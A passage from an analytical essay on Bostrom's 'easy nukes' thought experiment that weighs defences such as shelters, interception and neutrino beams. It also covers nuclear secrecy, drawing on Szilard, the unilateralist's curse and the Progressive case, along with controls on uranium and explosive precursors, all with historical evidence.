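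The testers learned how much by trial and error. After a successful 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957, they adopted a depth in feet of 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The first test at exactly that depth, Blanca in October 1958, broke through to the surface and released radioactive material. The general rule later became

depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3),

with a minimum of 600 feet. For 15 kilotons this gives about 990 feet, or 300 meters, nearly the height of the Eiffel Tower. Even that was not always enough. In December 1970 the Baneberry test, of about 10 kilotons, vented through a fissure although it was some 900 feet down, slightly deeper than the rule requires. Monitors tracked its radioactive material as far as the Canadian border, and the United States suspended testing for seven months. Investigators blamed a combination of wet clay, a buried ledge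 of hard rock and a nearby fault, though the exact cause is still uncertain.

Exploding the bomb in a subway or a deep basement would make some difference. The textbook's chapter *Shock Effects of Surface and Subsurface Bursts* notes that a deeper explosion puts less of its energy into the air. But the crater at first gets bigger with depth, and a subway is far too shallow to contain the explosion.

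Enough rock can contain a nuclear explosion, but it must surround the bomb before the bomb explodes. A government able to put 300 meters of rock on top of a bomb would already have found it, and could more easily take it apart.

### The case for shelters

Advocates of civil defense wanted to protect the people around a nuclear explosion, which did not require containing it, and Hiroshima gave them good evidence that this was possible. Within 0.6 miles of the point below the explosion, 26,700 of 31,200 people died. Between 1.6 and 3.1 miles, 1,700 of 80,300 died. Survival also depended heavily on shelter. Among school staff and pupils who were outdoors, half survived at 1.3 miles, while in concrete buildings half survived at 0.12 miles, or about 190 meters. A direct comparison of the two groups implies that the area in which most people died was more than a hundred times as large for those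 outdoors.

Glasstone and Dolan also describe a study of 1,600 people who were in reinforced-concrete buildings between 0.3 and 0.75 miles from ground zero in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At those distances, 90 to 100 per cent of people in the open died. In moderately damaged buildings, 14 per cent died outright and 47 per cent had no reported injury. The people in the buildings were there by chance, so their protection did not depend on a warning.

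This evidence slightly overstates how well a building would protect people from a bomb on the ground. The people 190 meters from ground zero in Hiroshima were about 630 meters from the bomb, because it exploded in the air above them. At 190 meters from a 15-kiloton bomb on the ground, the overpressure would be well over 100 psi, enough to kill nearly everyone even without collapsing walls or flying glass. But half a kilometer farther away, a strong building would still help a great deal.

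Purpose-built shelters can protect people better than ordinary offices. Swiss law has required them in new housing since the 1960s, and Switzerland now has shelter space for about nine million people, roughly its whole population. The standard design withstands an overpressure of one bar, or 14.5 psi. A 15-kiloton bomb exploded on the ground produces that pressure about 600 meters away. If everyone were in a shelter, the blast would therefore kill people over little more than 1 square kilometer, compared with nearly 4 if they were in ordinary houses. Shelters also keep out most of the radiation from fallout.

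The United States considered similar programs in the 1960s. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for $93 million for fallout shelters and set off a national fashion for building them at home, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961*. The government planned to survey public buildings, mark those that could serve as shelters, and stock them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara claimed in Time's *The Sheltered Life* that marking the buildings alone would save at least 10 to 15 million lives. In 1965 he gave Congress estimates that a full fallout-shelter program costing about $5 billion would reduce deaths in an early Soviet attack on American cities from around 149 million to 120 million. The program would have cost only about $170 for each life saved, but 120 million people would still have died.

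Fallout shelters mainly help people downwind of an explosion. People closer to it need blast shelters, which must be much stronger. American analysts worked out the cost of building blast shelters in 213 urban areas. The physicist Eugene Wigner led studies of connected tunnels under cities, which would let people enter quickly and leave through an undamaged district. By the late 1960s, advocates put the cost of a well-built blast shelter at about $200 per person, or $40 billion for 200 million Americans, a little over 4 per cent of a year's national output. At the same price after inflation, shelters for everyone on Earth would cost about $15 trillion today, roughly an eighth of a year's world output. That would be well worth paying if shelters could prevent the devastation of civilization.

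Scientists disagreed about civil defense. In Time's *Coffins or Shields*, the strategist Herman Kahn argued that it could save millions of lives and might decide whether Western ideals survived. The biologist Barry Commoner thought there was "no way out through a shelter program." Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a program would be prudent but feared that home shelters would be obsolete before Americans finished building them.

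Edward Teller, one of the main inventors of the hydrogen bomb, was the best-known advocate of defense and was still arguing for it in *Reader's Digest* in November 1982. The physicist Frank von Hippel (1983) replied with a list of what he called Teller's myths, including that people could easily mitigate the effects of nuclear war, that Soviet civil defense could be highly effective, and that defensive nuclear weapons could protect the United States. This is an opponent's summary, and the word "easily" is its weak point. The evidence from Hiroshima supports the more modest claim that shelters would save a large share of the people who reached them in time.

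### A bomb that gives no warning

The main problem with sheltering from an easy bomb is reaching the shelter in time. Even shelter advocates in the 1960s considered the short warning of a missile attack one of their hardest problems, because a Soviet missile took about half an hour to arrive. Earlier plans to evacuate 170 American cities had assumed two and a half hours of warning, and planners expected just two practice alerts a year to cost the economy around $400 million. Swiss householders may use their shelters as cellars if they can clear them within five days.

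With a hidden bomb, the flash is the only warning. A person one mile from a 15-kiloton explosion has about three seconds before the blast arrives, and a person half a mile away has much less. This is long enough to drop to the floor, which the dummies showed is worth doing, but not to reach a shelter. Better sirens would not give people more time, because no alarm can travel faster than the light from the explosion.

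People would therefore have to be in the shelters before the explosion. Sleeping in them would protect people for about a third of the day, and an attacker could attack at another time. For full protection, everyone would have to live, work and go to school in them.

People's willingness to live underground would depend on the risk. Suppose that small bombs destroyed seven cities a year, the lower of the two rates estimated from mass shootings and pilots. If the bombers chose among the world's 548 cities of at least a million people, each city would be bombed about once every 78 years on average. Few people would spend their lives underground to avoid that risk. At 400 bombs a year, each city would be bombed about every 16 months. People would then have strong reason to take shelter, but just as much reason to leave the city, which would be cheaper and more pleasant than living in a bunker.

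Shelters also protect only against attackers who are outside. In Bostrom's world, the people entering a shelter would include anyone in the neighborhood who wanted to destroy it. A bomb in a crowded tunnel might kill more people than the same bomb in the street above, so guards would have to search everybody at the door every day.

The best protection without a warning would be to rebuild the city in reinforced concrete, since the survivors in Hiroshima's concrete buildings had no warning either. If every building protected its occupants up to 20 psi instead of 5, the dangerous area around a 15-kiloton bomb on the ground would shrink from about 3.8 square kilometers to 0.8, and the blast would kill perhaps a fifth as many people. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would then take roughly 60,000 small bombs instead of 12,000. But a one-megaton bomb covers 16 times the area of a 15-kiloton one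 at any given overpressure, so switching to hydrogen bombs would more than cancel this gain, and the easy bomb is a hydrogen bomb in the case that matters most to Bostrom.

Fire would kill some of the people whom the concrete protected from the blast. At Hiroshima, a reinforced-concrete building 0.12 miles from the center stayed standing, but the blast blew in its fire shutters and fire gutted the interior. In Nagasaki, pipes broke inside so many buildings that the water pressure failed and firefighters could do almost nothing. In the Hamburg firestorm of 1943, many people died in basement shelters from heat and carbon monoxide.

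### Saving people and losing the city

Shelters protect only their occupants. Brodie (1946) pointed out in *Implications for Military Policy*, part of *The Absolute Weapon*, that the cities' buildings and industry would still be lost. With easy nukes, a few dozen to a few hundred bombs a year might therefore destroy enough ports and other infrastructure to cross Bostrom's economic threshold, even if everybody survived.

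Some heavy equipment can survive a nuclear blast. In the Nevada tests, a 12,000-pound lathe survived 10 psi, while three lighter machines beside it came off their foundations. A hydraulic press 19 feet high stood almost undamaged at 5 psi behind a brick house that the blast demolished. At Hiroshima, a bridge 270 feet from the center kept carrying traffic. Factories could therefore recover some of their machinery, and more if they had bolted it down and shielded it beforehand. Glasstone and Dolan caution that machines in Japan did worse than those in Nevada because fire and weather damaged them after the explosion. The bridge's survival is also a poor guide to the effects of a hand-placed bomb, which at the same distance would have left the bridge near the edge of a crater.

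A city is also valuable largely because people can live and work close together. The survivors of a ground explosion would return to rubble and a contaminated district, and they could rebuild, as the people of Hiroshima did, only if the bombing stopped. Living in shelters or behind concrete could therefore save some lives from easy nukes, but it would not protect cities.

### Stopping bombs in flight

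Defenders could also try to stop the weapon before it reaches the city. The radar expert Louis Ridenour argued in *One World or None* (1946) that even the most elaborate defenses would let a good proportion of the bombs through, and that a few would be enough.

His argument depends on how much a single atomic bomb changes what an air defense must achieve. Against ordinary bombers, a defense that shot down one plane in ten on each raid could win, because the bombers had to come back many times, and after ten raids only about 35 per cent of the original force would be left. A defense against atomic bombs has to stop nearly everything on the first day. If it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of a hundred bombs, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get through.

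Brodie supported the same conclusion with the example of the British defenses against the German V-1 flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, their best day, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England, and four reached London. Brodie observed that if those four had carried atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have considered the record good. He also argued that after five centuries of firearms, nobody had found an adequate defense against the bullet. He was replying to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had said in October 1945 that people had always devised a counterweapon or a defense against every new weapon.

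Interception looked no better a few years later. *Candor about the Art of Defense I*, by johnw, quotes a 1953 essay in which Oppenheimer said he did not believe that any measures to defend the cities would be a permanent solution to the problem of the atom. The essay also cited the air force's hope of intercepting 20 or 30 per cent of an attack.

Defenses have improved greatly since then. In April 2024 Israel and its allies stopped 99 per cent of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles, by Israel's count, but several missiles still hit an air base. An interceptor that works nine times out of ten is worth having against an enemy with one or two missiles. Advocates also argued that interceptors and shelters would reinforce each other, because interceptors would force an enemy to send many small warheads, and most people would then face blast pressures that a cheap shelter could withstand.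 Ridenour objected to the hope of complete protection, and his objection still holds for cities under a large attack.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, even a perfect missile defense would do almost nothing to protect a city. An attacker would not need a missile and could drive the bomb in by van, leaving interceptors with nothing to shoot down.

A stranger proposal has the same gap. Bolonkin (2008), in *Cheap Method for Shielding a City from Rocket and Nuclear Warhead Impacts*, suggests covering a city with a dome of thin, transparent film up to 15 kilometers high. Workers would spread the film on the ground and pump air under it, and slightly higher pressure inside would hold it up. Stones attached to the film would smash incoming warheads. He claims the dome would be a thousand times cheaper than existing missile defenses and would also keep out fallout, improve the weather and support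 television antennas.

The dome might not protect a city even from missiles, because an attacker could set the warhead to explode just before it hit the film. Bolonkin's own table of nuclear effects lists second-degree burns at up to 15 kilometers from a one-megaton explosion, so people directly below might still be burned through the transparent film on a clear day. The dome would not help against a bomb already inside the city, and if the film survived the explosion, it would hold the fallout in.

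### Disabling bombs at a distance

The most ambitious proposal is to destroy bombs remotely, wherever they are. *Destruction of Nuclear Bombs Using Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Beam*, a 2003 paper by Sugawara, Hagura and Sanami, describes doing this with neutrinos, particles that pass through ordinary matter almost as if it were empty. Neutrinos interact more readily at higher energies. At about 1,000 trillion electronvolts, roughly 70 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, a neutrino would travel on average about the diameter of the Earth before it hit something.

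A beam of such neutrinos, fired down through the planet, would be about a meter in radius when it emerged on the other side. Some of the neutrinos would strike the soil within a few meters of the bomb and produce a shower of other particles. These would split nuclei in the bomb's plutonium or uranium, and the fissions would heat it. In a finished bomb, the surrounding explosive would catch fire after about 100 seconds. Plutonium stored separately would melt after about 1,000 seconds.

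The burning explosive would set off a weak nuclear explosion, or "fizzle", which Sugawara and his colleagues put at about 3 per cent of the bomb's full power. For a 15-kiloton bomb, that is equivalent to 450 tons of TNT. By the cube-root rule, any given level of damage would reach 31 per cent as far as in the full explosion and cover about a tenth of the area. This reduction would do little to protect people close to the bomb. For a hydrogen bomb, Sugawara and his colleagues are not sure whether the beam would only break it or set it off completely.

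"Destruction of Nuclear Bombs Using Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Beam" estimates that, with magnets of about the strength available in 2003, the accelerator would have to be 1,000 kilometers around. The paper calls this "totally ridiculous", so the accelerator would have to wait for magnets at least ten times as strong. By the paper's estimates, it would cost $100 billion or more and might use over 50 gigawatts, more than the whole of Great Britain used. Development might take a century. The paper concludes that only an organization of all the world's countries could build it, a "World Government" that would use the beam to enforce its rules. A world with such an organization would already have left Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition in one important respect.

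An operator would also have to know the bomb's location to within about a meter. The proposal includes using a weaker beam to find bombs by detecting the products of the fissions it causes. But scanning every cellar in the world with such a narrow beam would take far too long, so the police would still have to find the bombs.

The neutrino beam method works only because real nuclear bombs contain fissile material, which multiplies the small amount of energy the beam delivers. The beam brings only about 1,000 joules per second to each square meter, about as much as bright sunshine. Plutonium would heat up from its own fissions, but Bostrom's bomb, made of glass, metal and a battery, might just get warm. The beam would still give anyone standing beside the bomb a lethal dose of radiation within seconds, so it might kill the bomber and leave the bomb in working order.

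### If money were no object

Many of these obstacles are matters of cost. A rich enough civilization could build shelters for everyone, replace every brick house with reinforced concrete, and perhaps even build the neutrino accelerator. Prices can fall a long way, as the history of uranium enrichment shows, so a defense's high price now is a weak reason to think it will always be too expensive.

Other obstacles would remain however much a city spent. The bomb releases its energy before anything can react, so a defense has to be in place beforehand, and it has to be everywhere if nobody knows where the bomb is. No defense can protect people if it still lets them stand beside the bomb. The bomb also destroys everything within the crater, however well built. Future technology might shrink the affected area, but it would have to shrink it to almost nothing before it stopped mattering much who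 owned a bomb.

The nearest thing to a full defense that known physics allows is an underground city divided into many small cells. If 300 meters of suitable rock separated each cell from the next, and heavy gates in the connecting tunnels opened only to let people through, a 15-kiloton bomb might destroy one cell and leave the others usable. For a one-megaton bomb, the testers' rule gives a separation of about 1,200 meters. Such a city would be extraordinarily expensive to build, and much of its safety would come from the distance between its inhabitants, who could be spread out on the surface at lower cost.

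## Could the knowledge or the materials be kept out of reach?

Governments could probably delay the spread of an easy bomb, but they could not keep the method or the ingredients from everyone for long. Restriction has worked fairly well against real nuclear weapons because a bomb-maker needs uranium and a factory, and inspectors can look for both. Secrecy alone has mostly slowed people who still had years of work to do, but someone making a bomb from glass and batteries would need only an afternoon and would already have most of the ingredients at home.

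### Szilard's campaign

Anyone who wants other scientists to keep quiet about a danger has to tell them what it is. The real Szilard faced this problem in 1939. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews.

On 2 February 1939, soon after news of fission reached New York, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few able to test whether fission releases neutrons. He explained that extra neutrons could make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might later send a cable about keeping the results quiet. The letter therefore disclosed the idea he wanted to keep secret. This did little harm, because Joliot's team was already working on the question, but the letter did no good either. Enrico Fermi, who had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first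 proposed secrecy, wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. The French waited for the cable, heard nothing for weeks, and in March reported that fission releases neutrons.

The campaign then came close to succeeding. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle but agreed to go along with the majority, and the physicists at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends won over leading British physicists, a group in Washington and Niels Bohr, who had doubts. Under their plan, authors would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Only cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would see copies. The French replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons found by the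 Washington group. They had misunderstood, since those neutrons came out some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot decided to publish anyway.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history from 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal mainly to one letter published in the American journal. Weart adds that Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, needed to be first if he wanted money to develop nuclear power, and thought bombs were many years away. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

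A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he did keep it secret after the senior physicist at Columbia asked too. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to vet papers on uranium, and within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. The committee was set up just too late to stop a Berkeley paper describing the first step toward plutonium.

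German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and tried to build their reactor with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, since the German project was also short of money and political support. But keeping the figure secret was useful only because Germany still had so much work left to do. Weart lists nine discoveries behind the bomb, made between 1934 and 1940. The physicists failed to contain the first five but could still protect the other four. In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard has only one discovery to hide, so he would have nothing left to protect if it got out.

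### When one dissenter is enough

Nearly everyone Szilard's group approached in the spring of 1939 agreed to keep quiet, but one laboratory's refusal ended the effort. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyze this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a secret, so the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group.

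If each of *n* people independently publishes a secret with probability *p*, it stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for leaks.

| Chance that each person publishes | 10 people know | 100 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The longer a secret has to last, the more likely it is to leak, because everyone who knows it has a new chance to publish it each year. For a secret shared by 1,000 people to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, each person's chance of publishing it in any given year could be no more than about one in 475,000.

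Nobody has to be malicious for harmful knowledge to be published. In the model that Bostrom and his colleagues use, everyone wants what is best for humanity, but each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. Suppose publishing is harmful, and the harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation). Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, and in a group of five there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will. If the harm is three times the typical error, each person's chance of being wrong is only about one in 740, but among a thousand people there is still a 74 per cent chance that at least one will publish.

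A well-meaning person could find respectable reasons to publish even the instructions for an easy bomb. They might argue, Bostrom suggests, that openness would let more people work on countermeasures, or that a government taking harsh measures for secret reasons is not accountable to its citizens. Someone who intends to keep the secret may also change their mind when circumstances change. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and told his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with setting off the British bomb project.

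"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when any one of several people could act alone, each should become less likely to do so. One way is to discuss the decision with the others, although discussing a dangerous secret may itself do the damage. Another is for each person to require a higher estimate of the action's value when more people are able to act. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person should act only if the estimate is above 0.54 when two people can act, and above 1 when four can. The third way is to accept the group's decision even if one still thinks it is wrong. Fermi did this in March 1939. So did American microbiologists in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in California could agree on safety rules in February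 1975. That precedent is encouraging, but the scientists had to wait only a few months.

A fair objection is that conformity would have suppressed a lot of useful dissent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that acting alone may have benefited humanity overall, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. It is a good reason not to apply the principle to every discovery, but the principle clearly should apply to instructions for destroying a city. The bigger problem is that the principle restrains only people who want to do right, and a person who wanted cities destroyed would publish the method deliberately.

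### Secrets by law

Governments can also forbid publication. Under the American Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has released it. The definition covers even ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, so lawyers describe such information as "born secret".

Some scientists had shown the limits of secrecy even before Congress passed the Act in August 1946. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes seminars at the University of Pennsylvania in which young lecturers and students explained reactors, plutonium chemistry and the detonation of atomic bombs. By design, none of these physicists was an expert on the topics. They worked from the many papers on fission published before the war.

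The best-known test of the law came in 1979, when the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, had worked out the principle from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine planned to print his article to show that nuclear secrecy prevented public debate. In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered it not to publish. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could correct the infringement of press freedom, but if he wrongly allowed it, he might help to cause a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

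In June the magazine's lawyers asked Warren to lift the order. They had learned that two secret reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read them, and he kept the order in force. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

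The order therefore delayed the article by several months but made the secret somewhat less secure. By going to court, the government more or less confirmed that Morland was right, as a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained at the time. An official attempt to suppress the glass-and-battery method would have the same effect. A physicist unsure whether a rumor was true could find out by noticing which articles the police were seizing.

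Publication in 1979 did no obvious harm. It is disputed whether any new country has successfully built a hydrogen bomb since then, and no private person has. Building one takes a large industry and many skilled people, as Warren recognized when he wrote that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement. He therefore expected the article mainly to save a medium-sized country some time, which he thought was worth preventing because "time itself may be very important". The case for censorship would be much stronger with an easy bomb, since readers could follow the instructions immediately. But the censorship would also have to be perfect, because one small newspaper could defeat it by printing the instructions.

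Whether openness helps defenders depends on what they can do with the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared fields to advise AI researchers on what to publish. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because programmers can fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. A researcher who showed in 2003 how to copy a building's master key helped the owners much less, since the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. If no effective defense exists, publication mostly helps attackers, especially those who could use an idea but would not have thought of it themselves, which for the easy bomb would be almost everyone on Earth.

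### Controlling uranium

The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, discussed a possibility very close to Bostrom's thought experiment (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). A board of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer published it in March 1946. They wrote that if people could soon expect to get atomic energy from "clay or iron or some other common material", protection against its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". They thought the problem manageable because the evidence showed that nobody could make explosives on a useful scale without uranium.

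They therefore proposed an international agency that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, survey the world for new ones, and run the dangerous stages of production. Inspection alone would not have been enough, because a factory making reactor fuel can look much like one making material for bombs, and inspectors would have had to judge the owner's intentions. If the agency alone could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. It helped that rich deposits occur in fewer places than oil does.

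The plan required the United States to share much of what it knew with the agency. The consultants accepted that this would end the American monopoly sooner. They were willing to let the knowledge spread because the agency would hold the materials. Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations that June, with punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected this version because it would have opened Soviet mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs.

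The safeguards that countries adopted later leave the material in national hands, but they rest on the same facts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count and weigh the material, seal containers and install cameras, and treat 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as possibly enough for a bomb. The system has failed to stop some governments, including Iraq, which hid a large program until 1991, and North Korea, which built bombs. Its record against private people is much better. Police have seized stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium about twenty times since the early 1990s, and no known seizure was big enough for a bomb.

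The scheme also becomes harder to run with each new way of making bomb material. In 1950, American officials considered the possibility that particle accelerators would turn thorium into a fissile form of uranium without any natural uranium. They wrote in a paper published by the U.S. Department of State that controls on thorium might then have to be as strict as those on uranium. If the hydrogen bomb worked, tritium would need controls too. Governments could add thorium and tritium to the scheme because few people had a use for either, but they could not have controlled iron in the same way.

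### Chemicals that people already have

Homemade explosives are a better guide than uranium to how well governments can control everyday goods. Their ingredients include fertilizers, cleaning products and swimming pool chemicals, so a complete ban would be very unpopular. Instead, the European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which took effect in February 2021, bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above a set concentration, although countries can license some exceptions. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases and large thefts within 24 hours. The regulation also required the European Commission to evaluate the results by February 2026.

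The EU's current regulation on ingredients for homemade explosives replaced a weaker one that had applied since 2014. Under the weaker regulation, terrorists with homemade explosives killed 32 people in Brussels in 2016 and, while Britain was still a member, 22 in Manchester in 2017. In the first four years under the new rules, no homemade bomb in the EU killed nearly as many. But the Islamic State group had lost its territory by then, and many attackers had switched to knives and vehicles, so it is hard to say how much the regulation contributed.

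Determined people have often gotten around such controls. In 1972 the British government restricted sales of one kind of fertilizer in Northern Ireland. The IRA learned to use another kind that farmers could still buy, and in 1996 it set off a bomb of about one and a half tons in the center of Manchester. In Norway, Anders Breivik rented a farm so that he could order fertilizer without attracting attention, and in 2011 he killed eight people in Oslo with the bomb he made from it. The Norwegian security service already had his name on a list because he had bought a small amount of a chemical from a shop in Poland, but it had not followed up.

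The United States controls these chemicals less. From 2007 a federal program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required about 3,200 sites with dangerous quantities of chemicals to guard them and to check their staff against a list of suspected terrorists. The program covered factories and warehouses and did not restrict what individuals could buy. Congress let it lapse in July 2023 and had not renewed it more than two years later. Congress had also ordered a register of people who buy ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, but officials never finished writing the rules. According to federal prosecutors, an acquaintance shipped about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate to Guy Edward Bartkus, who later bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025.

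These controls are probably still worth having. They make some attackers give up, force others to build weaker bombs, and sometimes help the police identify a suspect. Breivik and the IRA built bombs despite them, but each attack killed far fewer people than a nuclear bomb would. A country can accept a control that stops nine bombers out of ten if the tenth kills eight people, but not if the tenth destroys a city.

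### A ban on glass and batteries

A ban on the ingredients of Bostrom's bomb would run into Szilard's dilemma. The consultants of 1946 could safely announce that uranium was dangerous, since few people could use the information. But a government that sent soldiers to collect windowpanes and batteries would reveal the ingredients, leaving only the "particular configuration" secret.

The world already has about 1.5 billion motor vehicles, nearly all of which contain glass, metal and a battery, as do several billion mobile phones. If the police seized 99.9 per cent of the vehicles, 1.5 million would remain, over a thousand times the 1,200 hydrogen bombs that might kill 15 per cent of humanity. Most of these would belong to people who would never build a bomb, so the outcome would depend on whether the police could disarm the few who would. If one person in a million were willing and confiscation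 stopped nine out of ten of them, about 820 bombers would be left. That would help, but some of them could build more than one bomb, and people planning an attack are more likely than most to hide what they need.

Substitutes would make the materials even harder to keep out of reach. People were making glass from sand and ash in hot fires more than 4,000 years ago, and volcanoes produce a natural glass, obsidian. People can make weak batteries at home, and a bicycle dynamo produces a current. Bostrom doesn't specify how strong the current or how good the glass must be, so some of these substitutes might not work. But a government couldn't count on them failing, and it could hardly allow anyone to test them.

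Keeping the materials out of reach might do as much harm as the bombs. Bostrom supposes that in the end nobody would use electricity or glass. When the first public power stations opened in 1882, world output per person was roughly a tenth of today's. A world that gave up electricity would not fall all the way back to that level, but it would very likely lose enough output to cross Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation. It might also reach his threshold for deaths, because about half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic fertilizer, and the factories that make it need electricity.

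Governments would therefore do better to ban only the ingredient people could most easily do without, which is probably glass. Plastic can replace glass in most windows and bottles, but not in all laboratory equipment or in the optical fibers that carry the internet. Glass would also be the hardest of the three ingredients to clear away, because it doesn't rust or rot, and farmers still plow up pieces that the Romans threw out.

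### Forgoing the research

It would be better never to discover the method. Bostrom calls this approach technological relinquishment and thinks it is hopeless as a general policy. To be sure of never drawing a black ball, humanity would have to stop nearly all invention everywhere, and he considers the resulting permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe.

Giving up one dangerous line of research is much more realistic, as long as people can tell which line is dangerous. People can tell that laser enrichment of uranium is dangerous because they know what enriched uranium is for. In 1933 nobody had a comparable reason to stop nuclear physics. Rutherford considered energy from atoms a fantasy, and Szilard learned of the danger by thinking of the chain reaction himself. Anyone able to warn of the danger would already have made the discovery, so no warning could have prevented it.

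Scientists often excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else will do it if they don't. Bostrom replies that if the work makes no difference to when a discovery happens, it wastes time and money, and the scientist should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, stopping delays the danger, and even a month's delay may matter when each month brings some risk of disaster.

### When delay helps

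Bostrom's more practical proposal is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defense that arrives before the weapon leaves no period in which the weapon is unopposed.

Suppose somebody discovers the easy method in ten years and engineers have a complete defense in thirty. The world is then exposed for twenty years. If scientists delay the method by five years without delaying the defense, the exposure falls to fifteen years. At 400 small bombs a year and 100,000 deaths per bomb, that would save about 200 million lives.

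If no defense ever arrives, a five-year delay only postpones the start of a permanent exposure. Bostrom accepts that differential development alone cannot solve a problem in which destruction keeps its advantage even when technology is as advanced as it can get. Easy nukes looks like such a problem, since a defense would have to protect a city from a bomb that is already inside it. The delay would still give everyone five more years of ordinary life, and Bostrom observes that many people would prefer the disaster to come after they and their families are dead. Governments could also use the time to prepare other measures, such as better policing. But more research on shielding would be a poor use of those years unless someone had an idea of how to get around the physics.

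### The moderately easy bomb

Restriction could work much better against Bostrom's "moderately easy" bomb, which takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. He doesn't say what they build it from. If they can get everything at a supermarket, controls on materials would work no better than against the easy bomb. But if the bomb requires even one part or material with few other uses, governments could license the sellers and track the buyers, as they do with uranium.

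Suppose 200 groups tried each year and half succeeded. A hundred bombs of a few kilotons each would go off every year, which might be enough to wreck the world economy. If controls on one essential material stopped nine out of ten of those bombs, ten would still go off each year. That would be terrible, but civilization could probably survive it.

Controls also help by slowing the work, because a plot, like any secret, is more likely to leak the longer it lasts. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing heart and telling the police, the group has a 59 per cent chance of lasting a year without being reported. If a shortage of parts makes the work take two years, the chance falls to 35 per cent.

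Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first require special equipment and training, and that several years might pass before an average person could use them. During that time, laboratories could screen the few people with access, and governments could prepare for when screening would no longer be enough.

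## Could policing stop everyone willing to use a bomb?

Ordinary policing would stop some of the people willing to use an easy bomb, but it would miss far too many. A system that watched everyone constantly might stop nearly all of them. But it would have to cover almost every country, and whoever ran it could use it to become a tyrant.

### Searching for bombs

The most direct approach is to look for the bombs themselves. At a closed hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy on 5 December 1945, Senator Eugene Millikin asked Robert Oppenheimer whether the country had detectors that could catch a smuggled bomb. (Some accounts date his answer to 1946.) Oppenheimer replied that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, "my most important tool would be a screwdriver to open the crates", according to Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb*. The radiation was not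 very penetrating, and a lot of other material might surround its source.

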